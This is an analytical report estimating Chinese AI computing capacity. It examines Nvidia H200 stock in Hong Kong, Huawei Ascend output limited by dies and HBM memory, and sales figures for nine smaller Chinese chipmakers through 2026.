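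Nvidia may still have owned most of the chips in Hong Kong. A company normally records revenue when control of the goods passes to the buyer, and contracts could have delayed that until Beijing let the chips in. Nvidia could have had as many as 950,000 H200s in March, which would have been enough. Such a stock would also be consistent with its accounts. Kress said in August that Hopper sales earned a lower gross margin than the company's overall 75%, so each chip cost Nvidia more than a quarter of its price. The 600,000 would then have cost at least $4 billion, compared with total inventory of $32 billion at the end of July.

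Nvidia's forecast for the current quarter complicates this explanation. In August it expected a gross margin of 71% to 72%, and it gave the same range in November, after it had stopped shipping to China. Writing off $4 billion of chips would lower its gross margin by about three percentage points on its expected revenue of $130 billion, so Nvidia doesn't seem to expect such a loss. It may have written the chips down earlier or plan to sell them elsewhere, as it did with some of its surplus H20s in 2025. It should find buyers, since the median price of renting an H200 rose from about $3.20 to $4.00 an hour during 2025.

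Chinese companies or their suppliers may instead have bought the chips through firms outside China. Nvidia could, for instance, have sold them to a foreign server maker and left them out of its figure for China. The missing sales would then be worth about $13 billion. Nvidia has told investors that licensed Hopper sales to China were about 2% of its revenue, which would be badly misleading if it left out that much. Large hidden sales are therefore less likely than unsold stock, though smaller amounts could have been sold this way.

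The figure of 600,000 may also be wrong. It comes from two anonymous sources, who could have counted chips that Nvidia had set aside for Chinese customers but not yet sent. Kessler's testimony gives some reason for doubt. If very few H200s had reached either Hong Kong or the mainland by 14 July, nearly all of the 600,000 must have arrived over roughly the next sixteen weeks, at more than 35,000 a week, after testing in the United States. Nvidia had enough chips to do that, but it would have been sending them to a port where Beijing was holding them up.

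The chips seem most likely to be unsold stock, though the count may be somewhat exaggerated. Nobody has reported who owns them, whether Chinese buyers have paid deposits on them, or whether any are already running in Hong Kong. It is also unclear what will happen to them now that Nvidia has stopped shipping. A large inventory charge in Nvidia's next accounts would suggest that the company owned them, but the lack of one would leave the question open.

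### How to book chips outside the mainland

American export rules have treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020, while Chinese customs treats it as a separate territory. An H200 can therefore reach Hong Kong lawfully under an American licence and still need Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. This also makes the city a natural place for the part of each firm's allowance that has to stay outside the mainland, since BIS would normally refuse a Chinese company's application for H200s in another country.

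An estimator should decide first whether the total covers the mainland only, and then book each group of chips by where it is and who can use it. On the figures above, this gives:

| Chips | Estimated number | Where to book them |
|---|---|---|
| H200s received by large mainland firms | 30,000 to 70,000 | Legal imports inside China |
| H200s that Nvidia has sold but that are not known to have entered the mainland | About 20,000 to 90,000 | Chinese-owned chips abroad; leave out of usable compute until there is evidence that they are running |
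| The rest of the reported stock in Hong Kong | About 500,000 or more | A separate note, with nothing added to any total |
| Chips approved by Washington but not sold | Several hundred thousand, partly overlapping with the Hong Kong stock | Nowhere |

The second row is the difference between two uncertain figures, so it is only a rough guide. It also assumes that the sold chips stayed in Hong Kong or elsewhere outside the mainland.

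Deliveries of 30,000 to 70,000 H100e would raise ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million H100e inside China by 2% to 4%. Adding all 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would raise it by a third. The deliveries would not be counted twice, because ChinaTalk's count of legal imports ends before the H200. The small quantities that reportedly came through intermediaries should stay out of the legal count, because an estimate of smuggling may already include them.

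If a Chinese company installs H200s in a Hong Kong data centre and uses them from the mainland, they count as computing power that Chinese firms use abroad, even if the company owns them. If Beijing later lets the chips into the mainland, the estimator should move them from the foreign total to the mainland stock on the date they cross the border. A chip that Nvidia sold in October 2026 and that enters the mainland in March 2027 is part of the mainland's flow for 2027.

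## Huawei's Ascend chips: counting dies, yields and memory

Analysts can estimate Nvidia's sales from its accounts, but Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, doesn't publish a count of its Ascend chips. Ascend chips also reach Chinese data centres without crossing a border where officials might record them. Analysts therefore estimate Huawei's output from the dies, HBM stacks and packaging capacity it could obtain, the scarcest of which limits how many chips it can make.

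Four Ascend models account for nearly all the computing power up to 2026, and each needs different parts.

| Chip | Compute dies | Memory | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 1 of about 665 mm² | 64 GB, in 4 HBM stacks | 0.32 |
| Ascend 910C | 2 of about 665 mm² | 128 GB, in 8 HBM stacks | 0.77 |
| Ascend 950PR | 2 of about 400 mm² | 128 GB, probably not HBM | 0.51 |
| Ascend 950DT | 2 of about 400 mm² | 96 or 144 GB, in 4 newer HBM stacks | 0.51 |

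The 950 models are newer than the 910C but have less computing power, mainly because Huawei cut the compute silicon in each chip by 40%. Huawei's chip count therefore grows faster than its total computing power between 2025 and 2026.

### Dies from TSMC

Huawei's first large supply of dies came from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes Nvidia's chips. Export controls forbid TSMC from making Ascend dies for Huawei, but *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that Huawei received more than 2.9 million of them. Huawei bought roughly $500 million of wafers in 2024 through a front company, Sophgo, according to Epoch AI.

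The two figures are consistent. About 80 dies of 665 mm² fit on a standard 300 mm wafer, so 2.9 million dies need at least 36,000 wafers, which implies a price of at most $13,800 per wafer. If three-quarters of the dies worked, Huawei needed about 48,000 wafers, at roughly $10,300 each. Both prices are plausible for this type of wafer.

Each 910C uses two dies, so the 2.9 million dies would be enough for 1.45 million chips, or 1.16 million if one package in five fails. The lower figure is about 890,000 H100e, more than the 710,000 that You et al. count for all Ascend chips in 2024 and 2025.

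Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 chips in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Those chips contain between 2.0 and 2.2 million dies. With the same packaging losses, Huawei would have used 2.5 to 2.8 million dies to make them. TSMC's dies alone could have supplied all the Ascend chips shipped in those two years.

Huawei also had dies from SMIC, China's largest contract chip manufacturer. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make about 2.5 million dies in 2025, enough for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. If both estimates are right, Huawei started 2026 with more than 2.5 million spare dies. Patel and colleagues also expected the TSMC stock to run out by about mid-2026, which makes sense if Huawei used those dies first. A teardown that Epoch AI cites found TSMC dies in the 910C, along with memory from the Korean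 companies Samsung and SK Hynix.

The stock of TSMC dies may also help explain the US Commerce Department's estimate of only 200,000 Ascends for 2025. Patel and colleagues consider that number far too low. It could be correct if it counts only chips with Chinese-made dies and most of the year's chips used TSMC dies. It can't be a count of wholly Chinese chips, because China made almost no HBM in 2025.

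### SMIC's wafers and the yield arithmetic

Once its TSMC dies run out, Huawei depends on SMIC. Patel and colleagues estimate SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. They call this conservative, but other figures are lower. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* describes a plan to raise Chinese 7 nm and 5 nm production fivefold to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of about 20,000. It also gives a 2025 capacity of 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month for the wider category of all processes at 22 nm and below.

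How many chips these wafers yield depends on the defect rate. Defects fall more or less at random across a wafer, and one in the wrong place ruins a die, so a large die is more likely to fail than a small one. The simplest model is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. Suppose that 40% of the 910C's 665 mm² dies work. Then D is about 0.138, and the same defect rate gives a yield of e^(−0.138 × 4.0), or about 58%, for the 950's 400 mm² die. The smaller die also fits on the wafer about 143 times instead of 80. Good dies per wafer rise from about 32 to about 82.

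The 40% figure is an assumption. Patel and colleagues call the yields of SMIC's 7 nm processes poor and model them as lower than those of TSMC, Intel and Samsung. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC gets substantially fewer good dies per wafer than TSMC. To illustrate the effect of die size, Epoch AI assumes a 70% yield for a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip. At the same defect rate, a 665 mm² die would have a yield of about 18%. The next table shows how the comparison changes with the starting yield.

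| Assumed yield of the 665 mm² die | Good 665 mm² dies per wafer | Yield of the 400 mm² die | Good 400 mm² dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 38% | 54 |
| 40% | 32 | 58% | 82 |
| 60% | 48 | 74% | 105 |

The smaller die helps most when yields are low, which is probably why Huawei chose it. At a 40% starting yield, a wafer makes 16 910Cs (12 H100e) or 41 950-series chips (21 H100e) before packaging losses, so Huawei gets about 70% more computing power per wafer even though each chip is weaker. In a September 2025 keynote, Huawei said again that the Chinese mainland would lag in manufacturing processes for a relatively long time and had to build its computing power with the processes available to it.

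The comparison assumes the same defect rate for both dies. SMIC makes the 950PR on the newer N+3 process, which may well have more defects. Its defect rate would have to be about 2.7 times as high for a wafer to yield the same number of good 950 dies as 910C dies.

Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, worked through below, is 1.07 million chips of the 950 series and 430,000 910Cs. If Huawei had no spare dies and lost one package in five, it would need about 66,000 wafers to make these chips at the 40% yield, or 5,500 a month. At the 20% yield it would need about 9,700 a month. These monthly totals are 12% and 22% of the 45,000 wafers a month that SemiAnalysis gives for the end of 2025, and 28% and 49% of the lower figure of 20,000.

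End-2025 capacity is the right comparison. JP Morgan analysts cited by Tom's Hardware estimate that SMIC and its partners take about eight months to turn a new wafer into a finished Ascend chip, against about three months for similar processes at TSMC. A chip that Huawei finishes in December 2026 therefore began as a wafer in about April.

SMIC also has to make Huawei's phone chips and other companies' AI chips on the same lines, and Patel and colleagues say that only a small share of capacity goes to Ascend. They write that 20,000 wafers a month would give millions of Ascend dies a month, but that many wafers hold only 1.6 million dies of 665 mm², including defective ones. At a 40% yield, they would give 640,000 working dies a month, or 7.7 million a year, so "per month" is probably a slip for "per year". Even so, the supply of dies looks sufficient in 2026 unless yield and capacity are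 both near the bottom of their ranges.

### The stockpile of foreign memory

Memory is much scarcer. BIS issued the December 2024 controls on HBM four weeks before it required full compliance. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in those weeks and 11.4 million in all. They put China's total from all suppliers at 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each.

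Epoch AI starts from the same 13 million stacks, of 16 GB each, and works out how many Huawei had left for 2026. It assumes that 80% of them went to Huawei and that 80% of packages work. It then subtracts the memory in the roughly 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs that Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025:

13 million × 80% = 10.4 million stacks for Huawei

(300,000 × 4) + (610,000 × 8) ≈ 6.1 million stacks in working chips

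6.1 million ÷ 80% ≈ 7.6 million stacks used

10.4 million − 7.6 million = 2.8 million stacks left

2.8 million × 80% ÷ 8 = 280,000 910Cs

On these numbers, Huawei lost about 1.5 million memory stacks in failed packages, enough for 190,000 more 910Cs. Chinese industry is relatively strong in packaging, and the export controls don't cover many of the tools it requires, but each failed package wastes memory that nobody can legally replace.

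The result is very sensitive to both assumptions because it is a small difference between two large numbers. A packaging yield of 90% would leave enough stacks for 410,000 910Cs, while a yield of 70% would leave enough for only 150,000. Changing Huawei's share of the stockpile to 90% or 70% gives the same two results.

Epoch AI adds 150,000 910Cs for smuggling, which brings its 910C total to 430,000. It assumes that Huawei used smuggled HBM in 2025 and so saved enough of its stockpile to make these extra chips in 2026. The evidence concerns two distributors of Samsung products, CoAsia and Faraday, which allegedly passed restricted HBM on to China. Patel and colleagues say that the memory travelled on non-working chips and that the distributors' revenues later returned to normal. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, describe a similar method, in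 which intermediaries send partly assembled modules into China, where the HBM is removed and repackaged with a Chinese processor.

Both distributors publish monthly revenue. Epoch AI treats revenue above the usual level as sales of smuggled HBM, converts it to memory at $15 per gigabyte, and attributes 80% of that memory to Huawei. It calls the result highly speculative. The price may be the weakest assumption. Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reports that Chinese firms buying HBM on the grey market typically pay several times what buyers elsewhere pay. If the distributors charged $45 per gigabyte, the same revenue would correspond to a third as much memory, and the estimate would fall from 150,000 chips to 50,000. The $15 price could still be about right if middlemen took most of the markup.

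Epoch AI expects Huawei's stockpile of older HBM stacks to run out during 2026. Huawei can't use these stacks in its newest HBM chip, the 950DT, because each of that chip's four memory positions needs a later-generation stack of at least 24 GB. The old stacks can go only into more 910Cs. Liang (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, reported on 28 August that the 910C had sold out. This is weak evidence that the old stacks were nearly gone, because strong demand could also explain it.

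### What CXMT could add in 2026

CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, is the main domestic source of HBM. Patel and colleagues forecast in September 2025 that it would make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. The highest estimates are about 7 million stacks.

Much of the difference comes from timing. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT devoted about 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025 and would devote nearly 30,000 by the end of 2026. Twelve months at 30,000 would give 360,000 wafers. But Epoch AI allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the chip that uses it, so only wafers started by about July can end up in chips finished in 2026. If capacity rises in a straight line, CXMT would start about 86,000 wafers from January to July, in addition to at most 25,000 started in the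 last five months of 2025. The total is about 110,000, less than a third of 360,000. Epoch AI says its allowances for timing reduce its estimate of Huawei's output on domestic HBM by a factor of four.

Epoch AI's estimate is 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM. These contain 960,000 stacks, so Huawei would need 1.2 million if one package in five failed. Epoch AI assumes that XMC, a smaller Chinese memory maker, produces a tenth as much as CXMT, and that Huawei gets all of XMC's output and 75% of CXMT's. CXMT would then make about 1.4 million stacks. Without the allowances for timing, that figure would be about 5.6 million, not far from the highest estimates.

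The low figures look more accurate. Wang and colleagues estimate that 35% of CXMT's HBM dies work and that 70% of the stacks built from those working dies do, for an overall yield of about 25%. In June 2026 they wrote that CXMT was still struggling to produce a steady supply of eight-layer HBM3, the generation that the 950DT needs. CXMT also has a commercial reason to go slowly on HBM, since ordinary DRAM currently earns higher margins and provides more than three times as many bits per wafer. The prospectus for CXMT's stock market listing does not mention HBM.

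By late October CXMT was preparing to start limited production of HBM3E, the next generation, within two months. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* reported that only 20% to 30% of the chips were usable, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. Reuters' sources said the memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 in tests. A stack takes months to reach a finished chip, so this production can add almost nothing to Huawei's output in 2026.

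Huawei brands the memory in its 950PR as HiBL 1.0 and the memory in its 950DT as HiZQ 2.0, but has not said who makes it. Downing wrote on 25 November that no Chinese company yet made HBM in volume (*China's memory giants have a record year*, 2026). If that is right, Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 950DTs with Chinese memory may be too high. Huawei may also be using more smuggled HBM than Epoch AI assumes.

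### Why the 950PR avoids HBM

Half of the Ascends in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 are 950PRs. Huawei designed this chip for prefill, when the model processes the whole prompt at once before it starts to answer. Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic for each byte read from memory. Decode, when the model produces the answer piece by piece, depends much more on fast memory. Huawei can therefore put slower, more plentiful memory in the 950PR and save its HBM for the 950DT, which it designed for decode and training.

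Huawei describes HiBL 1.0 as a type of HBM, but Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones, which CXMT was already making in large quantities at the start of 2026. The 950PR, which uses HiBL 1.0, reads memory at 1.6 terabytes a second, half the speed of the older 910C. A purported photograph of the chip also shows the memory too far from the compute dies to be ordinary HBM.

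The quantities support Epoch AI. At 128 GB each, 750,000 950PRs contain 96 million GB of memory, while the 1.4 million stacks implied for CXMT in 2026 contain about 34 million GB. Huawei could not have planned to make 750,000 of these chips with HBM from CXMT alone, and smuggling on the scale Epoch AI assumes would not have filled the gap.

This choice explains most of the difference between the 2025 forecast and the 2026 estimate. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make only about 300,000 chips in 2026 without foreign memory. They knew it could use slower memory but thought such chips unsuitable for the leading language models. Epoch AI's figure for chips with Chinese HBM is a little lower, at 240,000. The other 1.26 million chips in its estimate come from the 950PR, the leftover stockpile and smuggling.

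The memory shortage has affected the 950PR to some extent. Reuters reports that its price rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000 by September. Demand could account for some of the increase, but ordinary DRAM was also in short supply worldwide, and Wang and colleagues report that CXMT's average selling price rose by about 57% in the first quarter of 2026 alone.

### The 2026 estimate, added up

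Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 converts as follows.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Probably LPDDR or similar, from CXMT | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Stockpile of foreign HBM, including what smuggling in 2025 saved | 430,000 | 331,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | about 870,000 |

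The total matches Epoch AI's figure of 880,000 H100e, apart from rounding. It is less than 4% of the 23 million H100e that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in the same year, and the share reaches only 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's intervals. Huawei's unit count nearly doubles from 800,000 in 2025, but its total computing power rises by only about two thirds, from 530,000 H100e, because the 950 is slower at arithmetic than the 910C.

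Chips with foreign memory supply about 43% of the computing power, while chips with Chinese HBM supply only 14%. Production of the 910Cs that use foreign memory can't continue once the stockpile is gone.

Counted by memory speed instead, the whole mix would equal about 1.15 million H100s. The H100 reads memory at about 3.35 terabytes a second, compared with 4 for the 950DT, about 3.2 for the 910C and 1.6 for the 950PR. Epoch AI gives a much lower figure for 2026, 0.3 million, but this matches only the 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM. It is not comparable with the 880,000 figure, which covers every source of memory.

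### Checks against sales, statements and prices

The count of Huawei chips for 2025 is fairly secure. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* reports IDC's figure of 812,000, which is within 1% of SemiAnalysis's 805,000. IDC counts vendors' shipments, while SemiAnalysis builds its number from dies and memory, so their agreement supports the count. Both figures count cards, however, and the computing power also depends on the mix of 910Bs and 910Cs. Replacing 100,000 910Cs with 910Bs, for example, would lower it by 45,000 H100e.

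For 2026 there are fewer independent checks. Epoch AI notes that its total of 1.5 million chips matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expects to ship. But half of that total, the 750,000 950PRs, is a production target that the press reported, so the two figures are not fully independent. Tom's Hardware wrote in spring that full-scale 950PR shipments would start only in the second half of the year, while Epoch AI dates mass production to the first quarter. A later start would leave less time to reach the target.

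DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publisher, estimated in April that Chinese vendors would ship 2.123 million high-end AI accelerators for cloud data centres in 2026, and that more than half of them would be Huawei's. That means at least 1.06 million Ascends. Huawei would need a share of about 70% to reach 1.5 million.

Revenue also suggests a lower number. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expected about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. The 2025 revenue works out to about $9,400 per chip for 800,000 chips, and at that average $12 billion would buy about 1.28 million chips. The mismatch is larger at market prices. At the prices Reuters gives for the start of the year, 750,000 950PRs and 430,000 910Cs would cost about $12.5 billion. The 320,000 950DTs would add at least $8 billion, even at the prices Huawei quoted before raising them in the summer.

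Other factors explain part of this gap. The revenue forecast came from orders Huawei already had in spring, market prices may include resellers' margins and tax, and large customers probably pay less. But the $12 billion forecast fits best if few 950DTs count towards 2026.

Huawei put the 950DT into use on its own cloud service in August, earlier than planned. But 聯合新聞網's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年*, an autumn article on a Taiwanese news site, reports that Huawei's rotating chairman Eric Xu described large systems of 950DTs as still in testing, with volume deliveries at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Some companies that turned to Ascend in the previous two months will have to wait until the second half of 2027. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer of AI models, plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, according to Inc. Russia. That project would take half of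 Epoch AI's estimate of 950DTs for 2026, so the plan is not evidence that the chips have arrived.

Huawei's public statements are harder to turn into chip counts. In September it said that customers had deployed more than 1,000 910C "super-nodes", groups of closely linked chips that work as one system, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*. If each has 384 chips, as in Huawei's standard version, that is at least 384,000 chips. Analysts think Huawei had made far more 910Cs by then, but this figure excludes those sold in ordinary servers.

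Xu has also said that Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China and that Huawei lacks the capacity to meet even domestic demand, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. The first claim is nearly useless for testing Epoch AI's estimate, because Nvidia's licensed sales of data-centre chips to China in the two quarters to October 2026 came to about 122,000 H200s at most. Huawei would be ahead even if it had made only a third of what Epoch AI estimates.

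The price rises are better evidence of a shortage than of its size. Reuters reports that Huawei raised the indicated price of the 950DT by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), and that 910C prices rose from about 90,000 to more than 110,000 yuan over the year. Buyers were competing for a supply that Huawei could not quickly increase. The same prices could result from a supply of 1 million chips or 1.5 million, depending on demand.

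### The inputs that move the total

The next table changes one input at a time in Epoch AI's estimate and shows the effect on Huawei's 2026 output.

| Input | Epoch AI's value | Alternative | Change in H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT's HBM output | About 1.4 million stacks (implied) | 2 million | +50,000 |
| | | 7 million | +480,000 |
| Packaging yield of the 910C | 80% | 90% | +100,000 |
| | | 70% | −100,000 |
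| Price of HBM smuggled in 2025 | $15 per GB | $45 per GB | −77,000 |
| 950PR production | 750,000 | 600,000 | −76,000 |
| 950DTs delivered in 2026 | 320,000 | 160,000 | −81,000 |

The table leaves out SMIC's yield because Huawei probably has more dies than it has memory for in 2026. CXMT's output could change the total the most, but producing 7 million stacks would require CXMT to have run at its planned December capacity all year, which is very unlikely given its reported yields. Each of the remaining inputs changes the total by roughly 10%.

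More of the late-2026 evidence lowers the estimate than raises it. If all four negative changes happened together, Huawei's output would be about 540,000 H100e, almost the same as in 2025. That case is pessimistic because the changes are largely independent. Output somewhat below 880,000 H100e seems most likely, mainly because many of the 950DTs will probably reach customers in 2027.

Adding Epoch AI's 2026 estimate to the 710,000 H100e for 2024 and 2025 gives about 1.6 million H100e by the end of 2026, or 1.25 million in the pessimistic case. Both totals slightly overstate the Ascend stock in China because, according to Xu, Huawei supplies a limited number of customers abroad. An estimator should count each 950DT from the date it reaches a data centre and leave the orders for late 2027 out of the stock.

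## Chinese AI chipmakers other than Huawei

Huawei made about half of the Chinese-brand AI chips that reached customers in 2025. Most of the rest came from nine smaller companies, whose chips are much weaker on average. In spring 2026 ChinaTalk estimated how many chips each company had sold to date.

| Company | What it is | Units | H100e | H100e per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-Head | Alibaba's chip unit | 470,000 | 70,500 | 0.15 |
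| Cambricon | AI chip designer | 170,000 | 44,030 | 0.26 |
| Hygon | Designer of server processors and AI chips | 160,000 | 26,560 | 0.17 |
| Kunlunxin | Baidu's chip unit | 200,000 | 25,800 | 0.13 |
| Enflame | AI chip designer | 80,000 | 15,000 | 0.19 |
| Iluvatar | Graphics chip start-up | 53,000 | 9,600 | 0.18 |
| MetaX | Graphics chip start-up | 25,000 | 6,075 | 0.24 |
| Moore Threads | Maker of AI and gaming graphics chips | 25,000 | 3,750 | 0.15 |
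| Biren | Graphics chip start-up | 12,000 | 2,304 | 0.19 |
| Total | | about 1.2 million | about 204,000 | 0.17 |

ChinaTalk credits Huawei with 1.25 million chips and about 700,000 H100e, so the nine firms nearly match Huawei in units but have less than a third of its computing power. Their average card has about a sixth of the computing power of an H100, slightly more than an H20.

T-Head supplies a third of the computing power of Chinese AI chipmakers other than Huawei. ChinaTalk counts each of T-Head's 470,000 chips as 0.15 H100 equivalents (H100e). If the true average were 0.30, the group's total would rise by 70,500 H100e. The counts for Iluvatar, Moore Threads and Enflame stop around June 2025, so the total misses some later sales.

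### Filings, shipment counts and announced orders

Company filings are the strongest evidence because directors are legally responsible for their contents. Hygon's report for the third quarter of 2026 (海光信息, 2026) includes a statement of this responsibility, although the quarter's accounts are unaudited. Stock exchanges also question companies that want to list. The Shanghai exchange sent Enflame questions in February 2026, and Enflame's April reply starts with its products and competitors.

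Recent stock listings have made much more of this evidence public, because a prospectus can give sales by product, which ordinary accounts rarely do. Moore Threads listed in Shanghai in December 2025 (The Standard, *Baidu's Kunlunxin valued at close to 23 billion eyes Hong Kong IPO*). Biren listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Iluvatar followed days later. Caixin Global's *Chinese GPU Maker Iluvatar CoreX Seeks 475 Million in Hong Kong Listing* (2025) reports that Iluvatar shipped 6,200 Tiangai and 9,500 Zhikai units in the first half of 2025 for about 277 million yuan, an average of about 17,600 yuan per unit.

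T-Head and Kunlunxin chips account for nearly half of the computing power produced by Chinese AI chipmakers other than Huawei, and the two companies' sales are the hardest to track. Alibaba includes T-Head's sales in its accounts without listing them separately. Kunlunxin applied for a Hong Kong listing on 1 January 2026, but the filing is confidential (TrendForce, *China AI Chipmakers Step Up Hong Kong IPO with Baidu Kunlunxin Filing*, 2026).

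Unit counts in filings can also mislead. Cambricon's 2025 annual report (寒武纪, 2026) lists 127,673 chips and cards made, 117,436 sold and 857,057 in stock. The units in stock can't all be AI chips like those Cambricon sells in its cloud business, which cost it about 24,700 yuan each. At that cost, the stock would be worth 21 billion yuan, but Cambricon's entire inventory was worth 4.9 billion. The stock hardly changed during the year, and most of it is probably small, cheap chips for cameras and similar devices.

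Shipment counts from market researchers such as IDC include companies that publish no figures of their own. According to IDC figures reported by Khaleej Times, T-Head shipped about 265,000 cards in 2025, and Kunlunxin and Cambricon shipped about 116,000 each. Hygon accounted for 5% of shipments by Chinese vendors, MetaX for 4% and Iluvatar for 3%. IDC's count for Cambricon nearly matches the company's own figure. Iluvatar's 3% is about 50,000 cards, which would mean it shipped about 34,000 in the second half of the year, more than twice as many as in the first. That is possible, since a disruption at its packaging supplier had interrupted production until February.

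Buyers' announcements are the weakest evidence because they describe plans. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon's Q1 revenue hits 423 million* cites a report that ByteDance pre-ordered about 200,000 of Cambricon's Siyuan 590 chips. At Cambricon's average price for 2025, worked out below, the order would cost about 11 billion yuan. Cambricon's largest customer that year spent 1.7 billion yuan, enough for about 31,000 cards. Even if that customer was ByteDance, it received less than a sixth of the order in 2025, unless server makers bought more on its behalf.

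Tom's Hardware reports that one customer accounted for about 80% of Cambricon's revenue in the first half of 2025. That would be about 2.3 billion yuan, more than Cambricon's largest customer paid it in all of 2025, so the percentage is probably from an earlier period.

Moore Threads has similarly announced a planned cluster of 100,000 cards with JD Cloud, the cloud arm of an online retailer, according to 杨 (2026), in *摩尔线程2026年第三季度营收达15.5亿元，同比增长1773.9%*. At 40,000 yuan a card, the cluster would cost as much as Moore Threads' total revenue for the twelve months to September 2026.

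Kunlunxin's orders may call for even more caution. The Straits Times' *Baidu’s AI chip unit Kunlunxin targets $64.6 billion Hong Kong IPO* (2026) repeats a report that investors who wanted shares were asked to buy chips worth three to seven times their investment. If so, the sales would be real, but some of the chips might sit idle because the investors had no use for them.

### From Cambricon's revenue to a number of cards

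Cambricon is the easiest of the nine to convert, because nearly all its revenue comes from data-centre products and its annual report gives both revenue and units. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a model of Cambricon's sales that relies on the same report. Revenue for the first half of 2026 follows from the third-quarter results in 郑 (2026), in *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍，营收95亿元、存货116亿元*, an article on the Chinese business news site Yicai:

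6.477 billion yuan of cloud revenue in 2025 ÷ 117,436 units ≈ 55,200 yuan per unit

9.526 billion yuan in nine months − 3.531 billion in the third quarter = 5.995 billion yuan

5.995 billion ÷ 55,200 ≈ 109,000 cards

109,000 × 0.26 ≈ 28,000 H100e

Cambricon accounted for 5% of the 2.008 million AI accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026, according to IDC figures reported by Baptista and Pan in *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. That is about 100,000 cards, or between 90,000 and 110,000 allowing for rounding in the 5% figure.

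The estimated price of a data-centre card could be slightly too low, because the 117,436 units include some cheap chips for small devices. Those chips brought in only 3.4 million yuan in 2025. If they sold for 500 yuan each, there would be 6,800 of them, which would raise the price of a data-centre card to about 58,500 yuan and lower the first-half count to 102,000. A change in Cambricon's prices since 2025 would matter more. If prices rose by 20%, the count would be about 91,000, still within IDC's range.

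The same method fails for Hygon. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was 9.1 billion yuan, equivalent to 165,000 cards at Cambricon's price, but the 3% share IDC gives it implies only about 60,000. Hygon also sells ordinary server processors and does not separate them from AI chips in its quarterly revenue. Cambricon's price does not suit every company either. TrendForce cites an expectation that Kunlunxin's 2025 revenue would exceed 3.5 billion yuan, which is about 30,000 yuan for each of the 116,000 cards in IDC's figures.

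### IDC's 1.65 million cards and DIGITIMES's 900,000

IDC counted 1.65 million cards from all Chinese vendors in 2025, including Huawei. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026) forecasts 2.123 million for 2026, a rise of 136%, which means that it counted far fewer in 2025:

2.123 million ÷ 2.36 ≈ 900,000

DIGITIMES counts only high-end accelerators for cloud data centres, while IDC counts accelerator cards more broadly. Many of the nine firms' cards are weak chips for running models, which a high-end count would probably leave out.

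Leaving out weak cards from smaller firms can't explain the whole difference. If DIGITIMES had included all 812,000 Huawei chips that IDC counted, only 88,000 would remain for all other companies combined, and Cambricon alone reported selling more than that. DIGITIMES therefore probably excludes some of Huawei's chips too, perhaps the older 910B, or has a lower estimate of Huawei's sales. If the only Huawei chips it included were the 653,000 910Cs in SemiAnalysis's estimate, about 250,000 high-end cards would remain for the others.

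Research firms also define "high-end" differently. Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* cites a TrendForce forecast that China's shipments of high-end AI chips will grow 83% to 5 million in 2026. That implies about 2.7 million in 2025, more than IDC counted from all Chinese vendors, so TrendForce must be including foreign chips.

The dispute affects estimates of market share more than estimates of computing power. IDC's and DIGITIMES's counts differ by 750,000 cards, which would amount to about 130,000 H100e at the nine firms' average of 0.17 H100e per card, or 7% of ChinaTalk's total for chips inside China. An estimate meant to include every chip should start from IDC's broader count and apply a low conversion factor to the weak cards.

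### The first nine months of 2026

IDC's figures show the nine firms selling much faster in 2026. T-Head had 7% of first-half shipments, Cambricon 5%, Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%. Together the four shipped about 380,000 cards, or about 67,000 H100e at ChinaTalk's conversion rates. Companies other than Nvidia and Huawei, including AMD, shipped 758,000 cards in the half, nearly as many as the 838,000 that Chinese firms other than Huawei shipped in all of 2025. At 0.17 H100e per card, the 758,000 cards would equal about 129,000 H100e.

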